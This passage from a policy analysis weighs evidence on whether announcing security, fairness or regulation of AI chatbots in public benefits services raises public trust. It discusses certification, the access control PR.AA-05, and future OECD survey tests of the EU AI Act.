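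A single experiment to settle whether visible protection raises trust would have to tell one group that an assistant is secure, a second that it is insecure, and a third nothing about its security. If the first and third groups trusted the assistant equally and the second trusted it less, that would mean people notice security only when it is missing. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison, but they use different systems, countries and questions.

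These results hardly change the case for managing AI as one more cybersecurity risk. Supporters of that approach want controls because controls reduce harm, and an access control such as PR.AA-05 can protect a claimant's record even if she has never heard of it. The results are only a reason not to promise ministers that gains in public trust will justify the security budget.

Supporters of a common minimum standard have more at stake, since part of a standard's appeal is that organisations can show they meet it. The evidence gives them little reason to put a badge on the chatbot's front page. A certificate may be more useful to the official buying the system, who has time to read the assessor's report and can ask which letters the assessor tried.

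People who put ethics first can point to the British stories, in which trust fell when decisions were hard to understand or challenge. But in the Belgian experiment, promises of fairness, human review and explainable decisions had little effect on trust, like promises of security. They can still argue that claimants deserve these protections, but this evidence doesn't show that announcing them would win more trust than announcing better security.

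Some indirect evidence supports restraint. Kleizen and colleagues suggest that governments may be able to avoid breaches of trust by concentrating on less contentious uses, such as chatbots rather than risk profiling. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Japanese experiment from 2020 in which people trusted chatbots more for simpler, more structured services. An agency that first used AI to answer general questions about housing support would be starting where people are more willing to accept it and an attack would do the least damage.

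The link between regulation and optimism is the most encouraging finding for those who want a legal duty, and later surveys may allow a better test of it. The OECD ran its survey in 2021, 2023 and 2025. If it continues every two years, the next surveys will be in 2027, around the time the AI Act's duties for benefits systems begin in December, and in 2029. Researchers could then compare how answers change in EU countries and in similar countries outside the EU. They would also have to ask people whether they had heard of the law, because a duty can hardly reassure claimants who don't know about it, even if it protects them.
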